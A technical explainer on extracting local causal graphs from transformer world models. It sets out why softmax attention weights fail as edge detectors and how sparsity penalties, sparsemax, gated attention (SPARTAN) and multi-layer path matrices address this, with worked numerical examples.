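# Sparse attention penalties for recovering local causal graphs in sequence models

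## What a local causal graph is, and why dense attention does not show one

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a set of tokens and passes information between them. A token is one unit the network processes, such as an object in a scene, a variable in a time series, or a piece of text. Language models are transformers that predict the next piece of text. A transformer can also be a world model, which predicts an environment's next state from its current one, with one token for each ball, car or robot arm.

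In an ordinary world model of this kind, every token attends to every other token at every step, whatever the scene, even though most things in most scenes don't affect one another at any given moment. Sparse attention penalties are meant to make the network's connections reflect this. They add a penalty to the training objective for each connection between tokens, so that the network keeps only the connections that improve its predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. The hope is that the remaining connections form a graph of what influences what at that moment.

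### Attention in a next-state predictor

Take a scene with three tokens, the balls A, B and C, each a vector holding a position and a velocity. An attention layer multiplies each token by learned matrices to get three further vectors: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. A's query and B's key together settle how strongly A reads from B, and B's value is what A receives. For token $i$ reading from token $j$,

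$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i^\top k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i^\top k_m/\sqrt{d})},\qquad h_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,v_j,$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The scaled product inside the exponential is the attention logit. The exponentials and the division, together known as the softmax, turn the logits into positive weights that sum to one.

Suppose A's logits for A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by this sum gives the weights 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so A's new vector is $0.67\,v_A+0.24\,v_B+0.09\,v_C$. Further layers repeat the operation, and a last step turns each token's vector into a predicted position and velocity. Training adjusts the matrices only to shrink the gap between predicted and actual next states.

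The three tokens have nine weights between them, one for each attention edge. An attention edge is a connection that carries information from one token to another in one layer. The three-by-three table of weights does not show a local causal graph, because the softmax never returns zero. Even if A's logit for C had been −5, the weight would still have been about 0.0007. Ordinary attention is dense in the sense that all nine edges are always open.

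### Causal graphs, parents and interventions

In a causal graph, the nodes are variables and the arrows are direct influences between them. In next-state prediction, the nodes are the state variables at the current step and at the next step. Every arrow runs from the current step to the next, so the directions are known and the task is to find which arrows exist.

Pitis, Creager and Garg (2020), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics*, write each next-state variable as the output of a function,

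$$S^i_{t+1}=f^i\big(\mathrm{Pa}(S^i_{t+1}),\,U^i\big),$$

where $\mathrm{Pa}$ stands for the variable's parents, the nodes with an arrow into it, and $U^i$ is random noise. The list of parents must have no idle entries. So a variable counts as a parent only if there is some setting of all the other inputs at which changing that variable alone changes the result.

Such a graph is causal, rather than a summary of correlations, because it describes what happens under intervention, which is an outside change to how one or more variables are produced that leaves the other mechanisms alone. If a player stops ball B with a finger, the finger now sets B's velocity and B's previous motion no longer affects it. The rule by which B affects the balls it touches stays the same. Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, express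 this with probabilities. The joint distribution is a product of one factor per variable, each conditional on that variable's parents, and an intervention replaces one factor with another. A causal model therefore describes a family of distributions, whereas an ordinary statistical model describes only one.

### The local graph

The global causal graph includes an arrow if the influence can ever occur, however rarely. On a billiard table with sixteen balls, any ball can at some point strike any other, so the global graph has all 256 possible arrows (sixteen next states with sixteen possible sources each), which makes it correct but nearly useless. Between collisions, only sixteen arrows are active, one from each ball to its own next state, and a single collision adds two. In *ELDEN*, Hu, Stone and colleagues (2023) found similar sparsity in three simulated household and kitchen environments,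 where the simulators' own records showed at most 3% of possible dependencies active.

The local causal graph is the part of the global graph that is active in the current state. To define it, Pitis and colleagues keep the functions $f^i$ and restrict the states on which they may act. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be a neighbourhood of the observed state. The arrow from $j$ to $i$ stays if and only if

$$\exists\, s,s'\in\mathcal{L}\ \text{differing only in variable } j,\ \text{and noise } u,\ \text{with } f^i(s,u)\neq f^i(s',u).$$

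The local graph omits each global edge whose source makes no difference to its target, given the other parents, anywhere in $\mathcal{L}$, the region near the present state. Since $\mathcal{L}$ is part of the full state space, every edge in the local graph is also in the global one.

For example, suppose a model predicts the motion of two balls in steps of a tenth of a second. Ball A rolls towards ball B at one metre per second, and B is at rest. The neighbourhood contains all states whose positions are within a centimetre of the observed ones and whose velocities are within a tenth of a metre per second of them. A covers about ten centimetres in one step, so if the balls are a metre apart, they do not touch from any starting state in the neighbourhood. Slightly changing B's position or velocity therefore does not affect A's next state, and slightly changing A's does not affect B's, so the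 local graph has no arrow between the balls in either direction.

If the balls are instead four centimetres apart, with A on course for an off-centre hit, they collide within the step. Balls of equal mass swap the part of their velocity along the line between their centres, and each keeps its own sideways part. Each ball's velocity after the collision therefore depends on both balls' velocities before it, so the graph contains all four arrows: A to A, A to B, B to A and B to B.

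When the balls are twelve centimetres apart, the graph depends on the size of the neighbourhood. A does not reach B, but the neighbourhood contains states in which the balls start two centimetres closer and approach a little faster. In some of those states they touch, so the arrows between them stay. In a neighbourhood ten times smaller, the arrows disappear. Pitis and colleagues take the sparsest graph that any neighbourhood of the state yields. The neighbourhood cannot shrink to a single point, because nothing varies there, so no source would make a difference and the graph would be empty.

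Seitzer and colleagues fix the whole state at its observed value but leave the agent's action free to vary, because they ask only what the agent can influence. Their graph therefore records which influences are possible in a given situation, not whether the action taken had any effect. For example, if a robot arm is close to an object and moves away from it, the graph still has an arrow from action to object, because a different action would have touched the object.

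The time step also matters. *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (Baumgartner, Lei et al., 2026) assumes that each local graph holds throughout an open region of the state space, and collisions satisfy this assumption only because the model moves in steps. Idealised hard balls touch for an instant, so the states in which they are touching have no volume, but the states that lead to a touch within the next tenth of a second do have volume.

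### Reading the graph from attention weights

Pitis and colleagues were also the first to propose extracting these graphs from a transformer. They wanted to use the graphs to generate training data for reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error. Suppose balls A and B are far apart in two recorded steps, but in different positions in each. Since neither ball affects the other, we can combine A's motion from the first step with B's motion from the second to create a step that never happened but obeys the physics. If $n$ recorded steps share the same $m$ independent parts, they give $n^m$ combinations. By their count, 2,000 recorded steps of a four-object scene, 80% of them free of collisions, could yield about 6.5 trillion combinations.

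The method requires identifying which parts of the state are independent at each step. The researchers trained a small transformer to predict the next state, using only squared prediction error as the objective. They multiplied the attention matrices from its layers and drew an edge wherever an entry in the product exceeded a threshold. They considered a sparsity penalty on the transformer unnecessary because the softmax already concentrated the weights enough. An alternative model, a mixture of simple networks with a sparsity penalty on its connection weights, worked well on artificial nine-variable systems but poorly when objects collided.

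In a two-dimensional world of four bouncing shapes, the thresholded transformer's graph came close to the simulator's true graph on unseen steps. The spliced data also helped an agent learn a version of the video game Pong. With 25,000 recorded steps, the agent succeeded 13.2% of the time, and adding an equal amount of spliced data raised this to 43.8%. With 250,000 recorded steps, the gain was smaller, from 78.2% to 87.8% with three spliced steps for every real one.

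These are good results for a simple idea, but the conditions were easy. The network received exact positions and velocities rather than images, and the scenes held three or four objects. For the bouncing shapes, Pitis and colleagues chose the threshold, 0.05, by checking candidate values against the true graphs on validation data. For Pong, they chose 0.02 by inspection. In two further tasks with a simulated robot arm, they replaced attention with a hand-written rule that objects more than ten centimetres apart are independent. Even on the bouncing shapes, agents trained with the true graph did better than those trained with the learned one, and they describe the gap as sizable.

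The application also tolerates some errors in the graph. A spurious edge rules out a few possible splices, but trillions remain. Only a missing edge does damage, because it allows impossible data in which balls pass through each other. Both kinds of error matter to someone who wants to read the graph as an account of the scene.

### Why no threshold need work

Other groups soon tested attention weights as edge detectors in their own environments. They reported the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen true edge scores higher than a randomly chosen absent one. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. AUC suits this question because it does not depend on the choice of threshold. If it is near 0.5, the weights barely rank true edges above absent ones, and changing the threshold will not fix that.

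| Tested by | Environment | AUC, attention weights | AUC, the testers' own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seitzer and colleagues | Sliding an object along a line | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| Seitzer and colleagues | Robot arm, pick and place | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| Hu and colleagues | Thawing food (grid world) | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Hu and colleagues | Washing a car (grid world) | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Hu and colleagues | Robot arm in a kitchen | 0.51 | 0.66 |

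Both groups had their own methods to promote, and their tests are small. The 0.42 is an average over five training runs with a standard deviation of 0.31, so the edge ranking was quite good in some runs and backwards in others. Seitzer and colleagues also tested only one kind of edge, from the agent's action to the object. Even so, across five environments, neither group found detection close to the near-perfect result on the bouncing shapes. Adding a penalty does not always help, either. Hu and colleagues also trained a regularised mask on the attention scores, and it scored 0.45, 0.47 and 0.52 in their three environments, no better than guessing.

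In 2019, researchers in natural language processing debated whether attention weights explain a model's output, a related but different question from whether they show what drives the world the model predicts. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention weights explain a text classifier's output, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and changing them should change the output. Neither held reliably in the recurrent networks they tested. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and a gradient-based measure of importance averaged 0.37, where 1 is full agreement. For one negative review, they constructed weights that moved the emphasis from "waste" to "was", and the predicted score stayed at 0.01. Attention did better on these tests in simpler networks that did not mix the words before attending to them. Wiegreffe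 and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the answer depends on the definition of explanation, and that a fair test must consider the whole model. They found that the constructed weights did badly on a simple diagnostic they designed, and concluded that the earlier work had not disproved the usefulness of attention. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) proposed using saliency methods instead, since they are designed to score the importance of inputs. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) judged the debate unlikely to end soon.

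Thresholding fails in general for a reason that does not depend on that dispute. In the earlier example, ball A has weights of 0.67 on itself, 0.24 on B and 0.09 on C. Suppose the values are single numbers, 1 for A, 0 for B and 20 for C, and that B's key and value stay the same whatever B does. Then A's new vector is 0.67 + 0 + 1.8 = 2.47. Most of it comes from C, the token with the smallest weight, and B has no influence. No threshold can keep the true edge from C and delete the spurious one from B, because B has the larger weight. A threshold of 0.05 keeps both edges, 0.3 deletes both, and 0.1 keeps only the spurious one.

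Training does not rule out this arrangement. If the weight on C is halved and C's value is doubled, C contributes exactly what it did before. The prediction error is therefore the same whether the network's dependence on C is visible in the weights or hidden in the values. The network can also put weight on tokens that contribute nothing without increasing the error. Even for a ball alone in the middle of the table, the weights must sum to one, and the network can spread some of that weight over distant balls as long as what they contribute does not make the prediction worse.

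A threshold also does not carry over between scenes with different numbers of tokens. Evenly spread attention gives each token a weight of 0.25 in a scene with four tokens and 0.01 in a scene with a hundred. A threshold of 0.05 would keep every edge in the small scene and none in the large one.

Even if we could tell exactly which tokens the network uses, those tokens might not be causes. Suppose each ball has a shadow, and the shadow is also a token. The network can locate a ball about as well from its shadow as from the ball itself, and nothing discourages a dense model from using both. An edge from the shadow would then be correct in the computation graph, which shows how information flows inside the model, but wrong in the causal graph of the table. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) builds "causality scores" for objects into its attention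 layers, but cautions that these are learned relevance weights, not independently identified causal effects.

A small attention weight can still have a large effect if the value it multiplies is large, so an edge is absent only when its weight is exactly zero. Softmax alone cannot produce such a weight, so the network needs another mechanism for switching edges off and a training objective that favors using it.

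## Attention connections that can be switched off

An L1 penalty has no effect on softmax attention weights, although adding one is the natural first attempt at making attention sparse. The penalty is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of a set of numbers, and statisticians have long used it to push unneeded coefficients to zero.

### Penalising softmax weights

The penalty on each token's weights is constant, because softmax makes them positive with a sum of one:

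$$\sum_j |\alpha_{ij}|=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}=1.$$

Ball A's weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 therefore give a penalty of 1. If A read almost only from itself, with weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the penalty would still be 1. Most transformers run several attention operations side by side in each layer, called heads, each with its own query, key and value matrices. Adding up the weights over every token, head and layer gives a larger number, but it is still constant. Its gradient is zero, so training proceeds exactly as it would without the penalty.

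Ebersberger (2025), in *Using Sparse Transformers as World Models to Improve Generalization*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, found by experiment that the most effective repair was to leave each token's attention to itself out of the sum. The penalty becomes

$$\sum_{l,h}\ \sum_{i\neq j}\alpha^{(l,h)}_{ij},$$

where $l$ runs over layers and $h$ over heads. Ebersberger multiplies it by 0.01 and adds it to the prediction loss. Ball A now pays only for the 0.24 on B and the 0.09 on C, a total of 0.33, and the network can reduce that by moving weight onto A itself. This does little harm, because a transformer layer adds its result to the vector the token already had (a residual connection), so A keeps its own information anyway. Attention to itself becomes a free place to put weight that would otherwise end up on distant balls.

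The unwanted weights shrink, but softmax can't make them zero. Ebersberger therefore adds a threshold inside each head that sets any weight below 0.1 to zero before the layer adds up the values. To keep training stable, the penalty uses the original weights, and only the prediction uses the thresholded ones. In Minigrid, a collection of small grid mazes, the resulting model generalised better than an ordinary transformer when training data were scarce.

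Without the threshold, the network can lower the off-diagonal penalty without giving up any edges, because the penalty depends on the size of the weights and not on the number of edges. The network can halve a weight and double the value behind it, which leaves the contribution unchanged. The threshold stops this from working once the weight falls below 0.1. Suppose C contributes 4 to A's new vector through a weight of 0.2 and a value of 20. The network could get the same contribution from a weight of 0.11 and a value of about 36, but a weight of 0.09 would contribute nothing. Each working edge in each head therefore adds at least 0.1 to the penalty, which makes the penalty behave a little like a count of edges.

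The threshold has drawbacks too. Once a weight falls below 0.1, the prediction no longer uses the corresponding value, so the prediction error provides no gradient through that connection to raise the weight again. The penalty keeps lowering the weight, which can recover only through changes elsewhere in the network. The threshold also limits the number of edges. Ten weights above 0.1 would sum to more than one, so a token can read from at most nine tokens per head, including itself. In large scenes, evenly spread attention would close every edge, which might prevent training from getting started. Ebersberger's mazes, with 82 tokens (81 grid cells and one for the reward), are already large enough for this to happen. The models still learned their training data perfectly, but the threshold could prevent learning in scenes with a thousand tokens.

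### Replacing softmax

Another option is to replace softmax with a function that can return zeros by itself. The best known is sparsemax, which takes a row of attention logits $z$ and returns the closest set of weights that are non-negative and sum to one:

$$\mathrm{sparsemax}(z)=\arg\min_{p}\ \|p-z\|^2,\qquad p_j\ge 0,\quad \sum_j p_j=1.$$

The solution subtracts the same number $\tau$ from every logit and replaces negative results with zero, so $p_j=\max(z_j-\tau,0)$, with $\tau$ chosen to make the weights sum to 1. For ball A's logits of 2, 1 and 0, $\tau$ is 1 and the weights are 1, 0 and 0. In general, any token whose logit is at least 1 below the largest gets a weight of exactly zero.

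Sparsemax has no setting for how sparse the weights should be, but two generalisations, entmax and sparsegen, add one. Entmax has a parameter $\alpha$ that gives softmax at 1 and sparsemax at 2, and it can produce zeros at any value above 1. Sparsegen subtracts $\lambda\|p\|^2$ from the distance that sparsemax minimises, where $\lambda < 1$. In its simplest form, sparsegen divides the logits by $1-\lambda$ and then applies sparsemax, so a larger $\lambda$ spreads the logits apart and switches off more edges. The table applies each function to the same three logits.

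| Function | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Sparsegen, $\lambda=-1$ | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Entmax, $\alpha=1.5$ | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Sparsemax | 1 | 0 | 0 |

These functions can produce zeros, but the training objective doesn't reward them. If the network shrinks A's logits from 2, 1 and 0 to 0.5, 0.25 and 0, sparsemax returns 0.58, 0.33 and 0.08, and every edge is open again with no penalty. The zeros also depend on how the logits compare. Sparsemax closes the edge from B whenever another logit exceeds B's by at least 1, even if B influences A. A causal graph should keep a ball's weak influence even when another ball's influence is stronger.

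Top-k attention, which is simpler still, lets each token read only from the $k$ tokens with the highest logits. This is useful when the aim is speed, because a fixed cap makes the amount of computation predictable. *Spark Transformer* (You et al., 2025) lets each token attend to at most 256 others and makes activity in the rest of the network sparser. Together, these changes cut the number of arithmetic operations by a factor of 2.5.

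A fixed $k$ suits a causal graph poorly because the number of true parents varies between tokens and over time. On the table with sixteen billiard balls, the true local graph has eighteen edges during a single collision. With $k=1$ the model has sixteen edges and misses at least two true ones, and with $k=2$ it has thirty-two, at least fourteen of which are spurious.

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) raise the same objection for language models in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*. After they trained the small language model GPT-2 with an edge penalty, only 0.22% of its attention edges remained active. With texts of 64 tokens, that is at most about 0.14 edges per token in each head, so most tokens read from nothing in most heads. Top-k can't represent this even with $k=1$. They add that imposing a hard top-k limit on a model after training breaks its performance.

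In natural language processing, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) had already asked whether exact zeros make attention easier to interpret. For *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, they trained recurrent networks and transformers to classify texts, some with softmax and some with sparse replacements. Attention in these models reads from internal vectors, one per word, computed earlier in the network, so they first checked whether each vector depends mainly on one word. Their gradient-based measure is 0 if a single word has all the influence on the vector and 1 if every word has the same influence. For transformers on film reviews, it averaged 0.76 with softmax and 0.72 with sparsemax. On single sentences from reviews, the drop was larger, from 0.73 to 0.63, but still left the measure far from the 0 that would mean one word per vector.

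A zero attention weight is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores a word, since other vectors may carry the same word's information. Meister and colleagues also varied the $\lambda$ of sparsegen on the film reviews and found that the sparser the attention, the less it agreed with other measures of each word's importance. They suggest that sparsity may push information into different internal vectors, and they found no evidence that sparse attention is more interpretable. They call the analysis preliminary and point out that the importance measures are not ground truth either.

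The result is a reason for caution about causal graphs, though the setting differs in two ways. First, Meister and colleagues changed the attention function without penalizing edges, so training did not discourage information from spreading. Second, each token in a world model starts out representing a separate object, so in the first layer an edge from C carries information about C alone. From the second layer on, C's token also contains any information it has taken in from other tokens, so an edge from C can carry information about other objects too.

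### A gate for every edge

*SPARTAN* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2024), a sparse transformer world model, uses a different mechanism. It keeps the softmax and multiplies each edge's attention weight by a gate that is either 0 or 1, so whether an edge is open is separate from how much weight the softmax gives it.

For each pair of tokens, the layer computes the product of query and key, as ordinary attention does. A sigmoid, $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$, turns the product into a probability, and the layer draws the gate at random with that probability of being 1:

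$$A_{ij}\sim\mathrm{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(q_i^\top k_j)\big).$$

The softmax weights $\alpha_{ij}$ come from the same products, divided by $\sqrt d$ as usual, and the gates multiply them:

$$h_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,\alpha_{ij}\,v_j.$$

If the gate $A_{ij}$ is 0, token $j$'s value vector adds nothing to token $i$. Lei and colleagues interpret the table of gates in a one-layer model as the local causal graph, where $A_{ij}=1$ means that $j$ is a parent of $i$ at the current step. The gates are computed from queries and keys that depend on the current state, so the graph can change from one step to the next.

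Suppose the query and key vectors have length 64, so that $\sqrt d=8$. Ball A's attention logits of 2, 1 and 0 then correspond to raw products of 16, 8 and 0. The gates from A and B each open with a probability of more than 0.999, and the gate from C opens with a probability of 0.5. In half of the draws, A receives $0.67\,v_A+0.24\,v_B+0.09\,v_C$, and in the other half the last term is missing. If training lowers C's raw product to −8, its attention logit drops by only 1, but its gate opens only about once in 3,000 draws. Because the gate uses the product before division by $\sqrt d$, a modest difference in attention logits can separate gates that are almost always open from gates that are almost always closed.

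The gates need no extra parameters because they reuse the existing queries and keys, so Draye and colleagues could load the weights of an already trained language model into the gated version unchanged. At first, the gates switch off many connections that the original model would have used, which disrupts its predictions. Adding a positive constant inside the sigmoid would open all the gates at the start, but the team found this unnecessary because the models recovered within a small number of training steps.

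### Training through a random switch

Neural networks learn by following gradients, but a random draw of 0 or 1 has no useful gradient. If the probability rises slightly, a given draw usually stays the same but occasionally jumps to the other value. Lei and colleagues address this with the Gumbel-softmax trick, which separates the randomness from the quantity to be learned.

Write $s$ for the product $q_i^\top k_j$. Drawing a gate with probability $\sigma(s)$ is equivalent to drawing a random number $u$ between 0 and 1, computing the noise $g=\ln\frac{u}{1-u}$, and opening the gate if $s+g$ is positive. The noise doesn't depend on the network, so the only obstacle left is the jump at zero. The trick replaces the jump with a steep but smooth curve,

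$$\tilde A=\sigma\!\left(\frac{s+g}{T}\right),$$

where $T$, the temperature, sets how steep the curve is. As $T$ approaches zero, $\tilde A$ approaches the hard gate.

A smooth gate alone would bring back the original problem, because $\tilde A$ is never exactly zero. Draye and colleagues therefore use a straight-through gradient. The model makes its prediction with the hard gate, which is 0 or 1, but training uses the slope of the smooth curve to compute the gradient. The result is only approximate, because it is the gradient of a slightly different function than the one used for the prediction.

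For example, let $s=-1$, so the gate opens in 27% of draws, and let $T=0.5$. If $u=0.8$, the noise is 1.39 and the sum is 0.39, so the gate opens. If $u=0.5$, the noise is 0 and the gate stays closed. But the smooth curve still has a slope of 0.21 with respect to $s$, so the gradient can still push $s$ up if C's value would have reduced the prediction error. Under Ebersberger's threshold, a closed edge gets no such push. The gate also opens at random now and then during training, which gives the network more chances to learn whether the edge is useful.

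The gradient shrinks as the gate closes more firmly. At this temperature the slope is at most 0.5, and the closed gate in the example still has 42% of that maximum. With $s=-8$ and the same noise, the slope is less than a millionth, so a firmly closed edge is hard to reopen here too.

### Counting edges instead of weight

The expected value of a variable that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise is $p$. The expected number of open edges in a layer is therefore the sum of the gate probabilities:

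$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\Big]=\sum_{i,j}\sigma(q_i^\top k_j).$$

This sum is smooth, so the training objective can include it directly, without random draws. In the example with raw products of 16, 8 and 0, ball A has an expected 2.5 incoming edges. When C's product falls to −8, the expected number drops to 2.0.

An open edge adds close to 1 to the penalty whatever its attention weight. B's gate adds 0.9997 at a raw product of 8 and would add practically the same at 16, although its softmax weight would be much larger. Halving a weight and doubling the value it multiplies, which lowers Ebersberger's penalty, therefore barely changes this one, and only closing the gate lowers it by a whole unit.

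An L0 penalty counts the non-zero entries of a table, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) classes both SPARTAN and the language-model version as L0. Draye and colleagues call their penalty L0 in one passage and L1 in another. Both names fit because the sum of the gate probabilities is an L1 penalty on the probabilities and also the expected L0 count of the gates. An L1 penalty fails on softmax weights, which must sum to one, but it works here because a token's gate probabilities don't have to, so all of its gates can close at once.

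Lei and colleagues argue for the penalty using a system with one true edge and many irrelevant tokens. For illustration, suppose A's next state depends only on B, the prediction error is 1 without the edge from B and 0 with it, and each open edge adds 0.1 to the loss. The total loss is then 1 with no edges, 0.1 with the edge from B alone, 0.2 with edges from both B and C, and 1.1 with the edge from C alone. The true graph has the lowest loss, but without the penalty the model with both edges would do just as well.

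We can use the same numbers to see why gates tend to settle near 0 or 1. If B's gate opened only half the time, the average error would be 0.5 and the average edge penalty 0.05. The total loss would be 0.55, compared with 0.1 if the gate were always open, so training pushes it open. Opening C's gate half the time would add a penalty of 0.05 without reducing the error, so training pushes it shut. This assumes that a useful edge reduces the error by more than its penalty, and that no other token carries the same information. If C carried the same information as B, for example because it was B's shadow, an edge from C alone would also give a loss of 0.1.

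### What still leaks through a closed gate

In SPARTAN's formula, a closed gate blocks a token's value, but the token's key still affects how much weight the tokens with open gates get. This is because the gates multiply the softmax weights after the softmax has normalized them over all tokens, including those with closed gates.

A small calculation from the published formula gives an idea of the size; it is an illustration, not a measurement on a trained model. Let $d=64$, and let ball A read from B through an open gate with a raw product of 8, while C's gate is closed with a raw product of −4. Leave out A's attention to itself. The attention logits are 1 and −0.5, so B's weight is

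$$\frac{e^{1}}{e^{1}+e^{-0.5}}\approx 0.82.$$

Now suppose C moves and its raw product falls to −8. Its attention logit becomes −1, and B's weight rises to $e^{1}/(e^{1}+e^{-1})\approx 0.88$. If B's value is 10, A's input grows from 8.2 to 8.8, or about 8%, even though B has not changed and C's gate was closed both before and after the move.

The effect can be much larger with more closed tokens. Lei and colleagues use traffic scenes with roughly 1,000 tokens. If one token is open with a raw product of 8 and the other 999 are closed at −8, the open token's weight is only 0.007. Deleting half of the closed tokens would roughly double it. A test that removes irrelevant objects and checks whether the prediction changes could therefore find a change even if every gate were correct.

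The sparsity penalty does little to prevent this leak. At a raw product of −8, the gate probability is so close to zero that the penalty's slope is about 750 times weaker than at 0, but C still takes 12% of the softmax weight in the two-token example. The raw products of the 999 closed tokens would have to fall to about −84 for their combined weight to drop below 1%. Only the prediction error can push them that far, and only where the leak makes predictions noticeably worse.

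The direct remedy is to renormalise, which means leaving closed tokens out of the sum:

$$\alpha'_{ij}=\frac{A_{ij}\exp(q_i^\top k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_m A_{im}\exp(q_i^\top k_m/\sqrt d)}.$$

In the two-token example, B's weight would then be 1 wherever C was. But when all of a token's gates are closed, the renormalised formula divides zero by zero, so the layer needs a special rule for that case. Closing one gate would also raise the weights of all the open ones. In SPARTAN's version, closing a gate removes one term from the sum without changing the others, which may make it easier to prune edges gradually.

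Draye and colleagues kept the original form. The fast implementation in their appendix differs from standard attention only in multiplying the weights by the gates, without renormalising them. When they trace how one part of the model influences another, they treat closed connections as having exactly zero effect. This is correct for their tracing method, which holds the attention weights fixed, but it leaves out a closed token's effect on those weights.

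The gate also depends on the closed token, since its probability comes from that token's key. This dependence is less of a problem, and some of it is necessary, because the network needs C's position to determine that C is too far away to matter. Pitis and colleagues' definition of a local graph also covers only changes near the current state. If C's raw product is well below zero, small movements of C leave the gate closed, so the gate meets that definition of an absent edge. The softmax sum does not meet it, because even a tiny change in C's key slightly shifts the other weights.

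Random gates can also add spurious edges to the graph. At a raw product of −4, a gate still opens in 1.8% of draws, so 1,000 such gates would produce about 18 spurious edges at every step. At −8, the expected number is 0.3. After training, one can remove the randomness by opening exactly the gates whose probability of opening exceeds one half, so that a given state always produces the same graph.

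## Combining the layers into one graph

A table of gates gives the whole graph only if the model has a single attention layer. Transformers usually stack several layers, which lets them compute more complicated functions. Lei and colleagues used three in both of their simulated environments. Each layer has its own table of gates, so no single table shows which inputs can affect which outputs.

Information can travel between tokens in stages, so a list of all the edges in every layer can miss connections. Suppose tokens 1, 2 and 3 each represent a ball. Token 2 reads from token 3 in the first layer, and token 1 reads from token 2 in the second. By then token 2 carries information about ball 3, so token 1 can receive that information too, although neither layer has an edge between 1 and 3.

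### The path matrix

Lei and colleagues keep track of such routes by multiplying the layers' tables together. For a model with $L$ layers, the path matrix is

$$\bar A=(A^{L}+I)\cdots(A^{2}+I)(A^{1}+I).$$

Here $A^l$ is the table of gates in layer $l$ (the superscript is a label, not a power), with a 1 in row $i$ and column $j$ if token $i$ reads from token $j$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The entry $\bar A_{ij}$ counts the paths from input token $j$ to output token $i$, and $j$ is a parent of $i$ if this count is at least 1. The original formula starts at $A^{L+1}$, which gives one factor too many for $L$ layers. Baumgartner and colleagues write it with $L$ factors, as here.

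The identity matrix represents the residual connections, which carry a token's own information to the next layer even if all its gates are closed. Without it, the product would include only routes that pass through an open gate in every layer. If a token read from ball 3 in the first layer and from nothing in the second, its row would be all zeros and it would seem to have no parents.

For the three balls, the calculation is

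$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}}_{A^2+I}\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&1\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}}_{A^1+I}=\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\0&1&1\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}}_{\bar A}.$$

The entry in row 1, column 3 is the product of the first row of the left matrix and the last column of the right one: $1\cdot0+1\cdot1+0\cdot1=1$. The middle term represents the path from token 3 through token 2 to token 1. In the first row of the result, the parents of token 1 are itself, token 2 and token 3. Token 2 has itself and token 3 as parents, and token 3 has only itself.

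The order of the layers matters. If token 1 reads from token 2 in the first layer, and token 2 reads from token 3 in the second, the two matrices swap places and the product is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\0&1&1\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Token 3 is no longer a parent of token 1, because token 1 attended to token 2 before token 2 contained any information about ball 3.

Entries can also be larger than 1. If token 1 reads from token 2 in both layers and every other gate is closed, the entry for that pair is 2, because information can reach token 1 in the first layer and stay there, or reach it in the second.

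### Charging for paths or for edges

SPARTAN's sparsity penalty is the expected sum of all the entries in the path matrix. With every gate closed, the sum still equals the number of tokens, since each token has a path to itself, so training can only remove the paths above this minimum. Draye and colleagues leave out the path matrix and add up the expected number of open gates in each layer. The two penalties are

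$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i,j}\bar A_{ij}\Big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{l}\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i,j}A^{l}_{ij}\Big].$$

Both penalties count a link more than once if the network uses it in several layers, but they treat relays differently. A relay is a token that passes on information it has read from other tokens. In the three-ball example, each arrangement has two edges, so the per-layer sum is 2 for both. The entries of the path matrix add up to 6 when token 2 acts as a relay and to 5 when it does not. The path penalty therefore favors the arrangement without a relay, which has the correct graph if ball 3 has no effect on ball 1 within the time step.

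The path penalty for an edge is the number of paths that run through it. This is the number of paths that reach its source from the inputs, multiplied by the number that lead from its target to the outputs. In the relay arrangement, the edge from token 2 to token 1 has a penalty of 2, because it can carry information about both ball 2 and ball 3. Under the per-layer sum, every open edge has a penalty of 1.

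The per-layer sum can even favour the wrong graph. Suppose four fixed magnets each pull on four steel balls, the balls do not affect one another, and a ninth object does not interact with anything. The network can let each ball read from each magnet directly, or it can use the ninth object's token as a relay that reads from the four magnets in the first layer and passes their information to the four balls in the second.

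| | Direct reading | Relay through the ninth token |
|---|---|---|
| Open edges, summed over layers | 16 | 8 |
| Paths between different tokens | 16 | 24 |
| Spurious arrows in the combined graph | 0 | 8 |

The relay halves the per-layer sum but adds eight spurious arrows, four from the magnets to the ninth object and four from the ninth object to the balls. The path penalty is lower for direct reading than for the relay. A relay is less of a problem for Draye and colleagues. They want a language model whose internal computation is easy to trace, and fewer edges help with that whichever tokens they pass through.

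The per-layer sum is also easier to compute, because it only requires adding the gate probabilities. Multiplying the layers' average tables does not give the expected number of paths, because the gates that open in the first layer change the vectors that the second layer uses to compute its probabilities.

Path counts also grow quickly with the number of layers. Lei and colleagues' version of Pong has four objects: two paddles, the ball and the score. With four tokens, three layers and every gate open, including those from each token to itself, there are 48 edges but $4\times5^3=500$ paths. Each edge then lies on 25 paths, so closing one gate removes far more from the penalty early in pruning than near the end, when most edges lie on only one or two paths. With 1,000 tokens, the same three layers would have three million edges and about a trillion paths.

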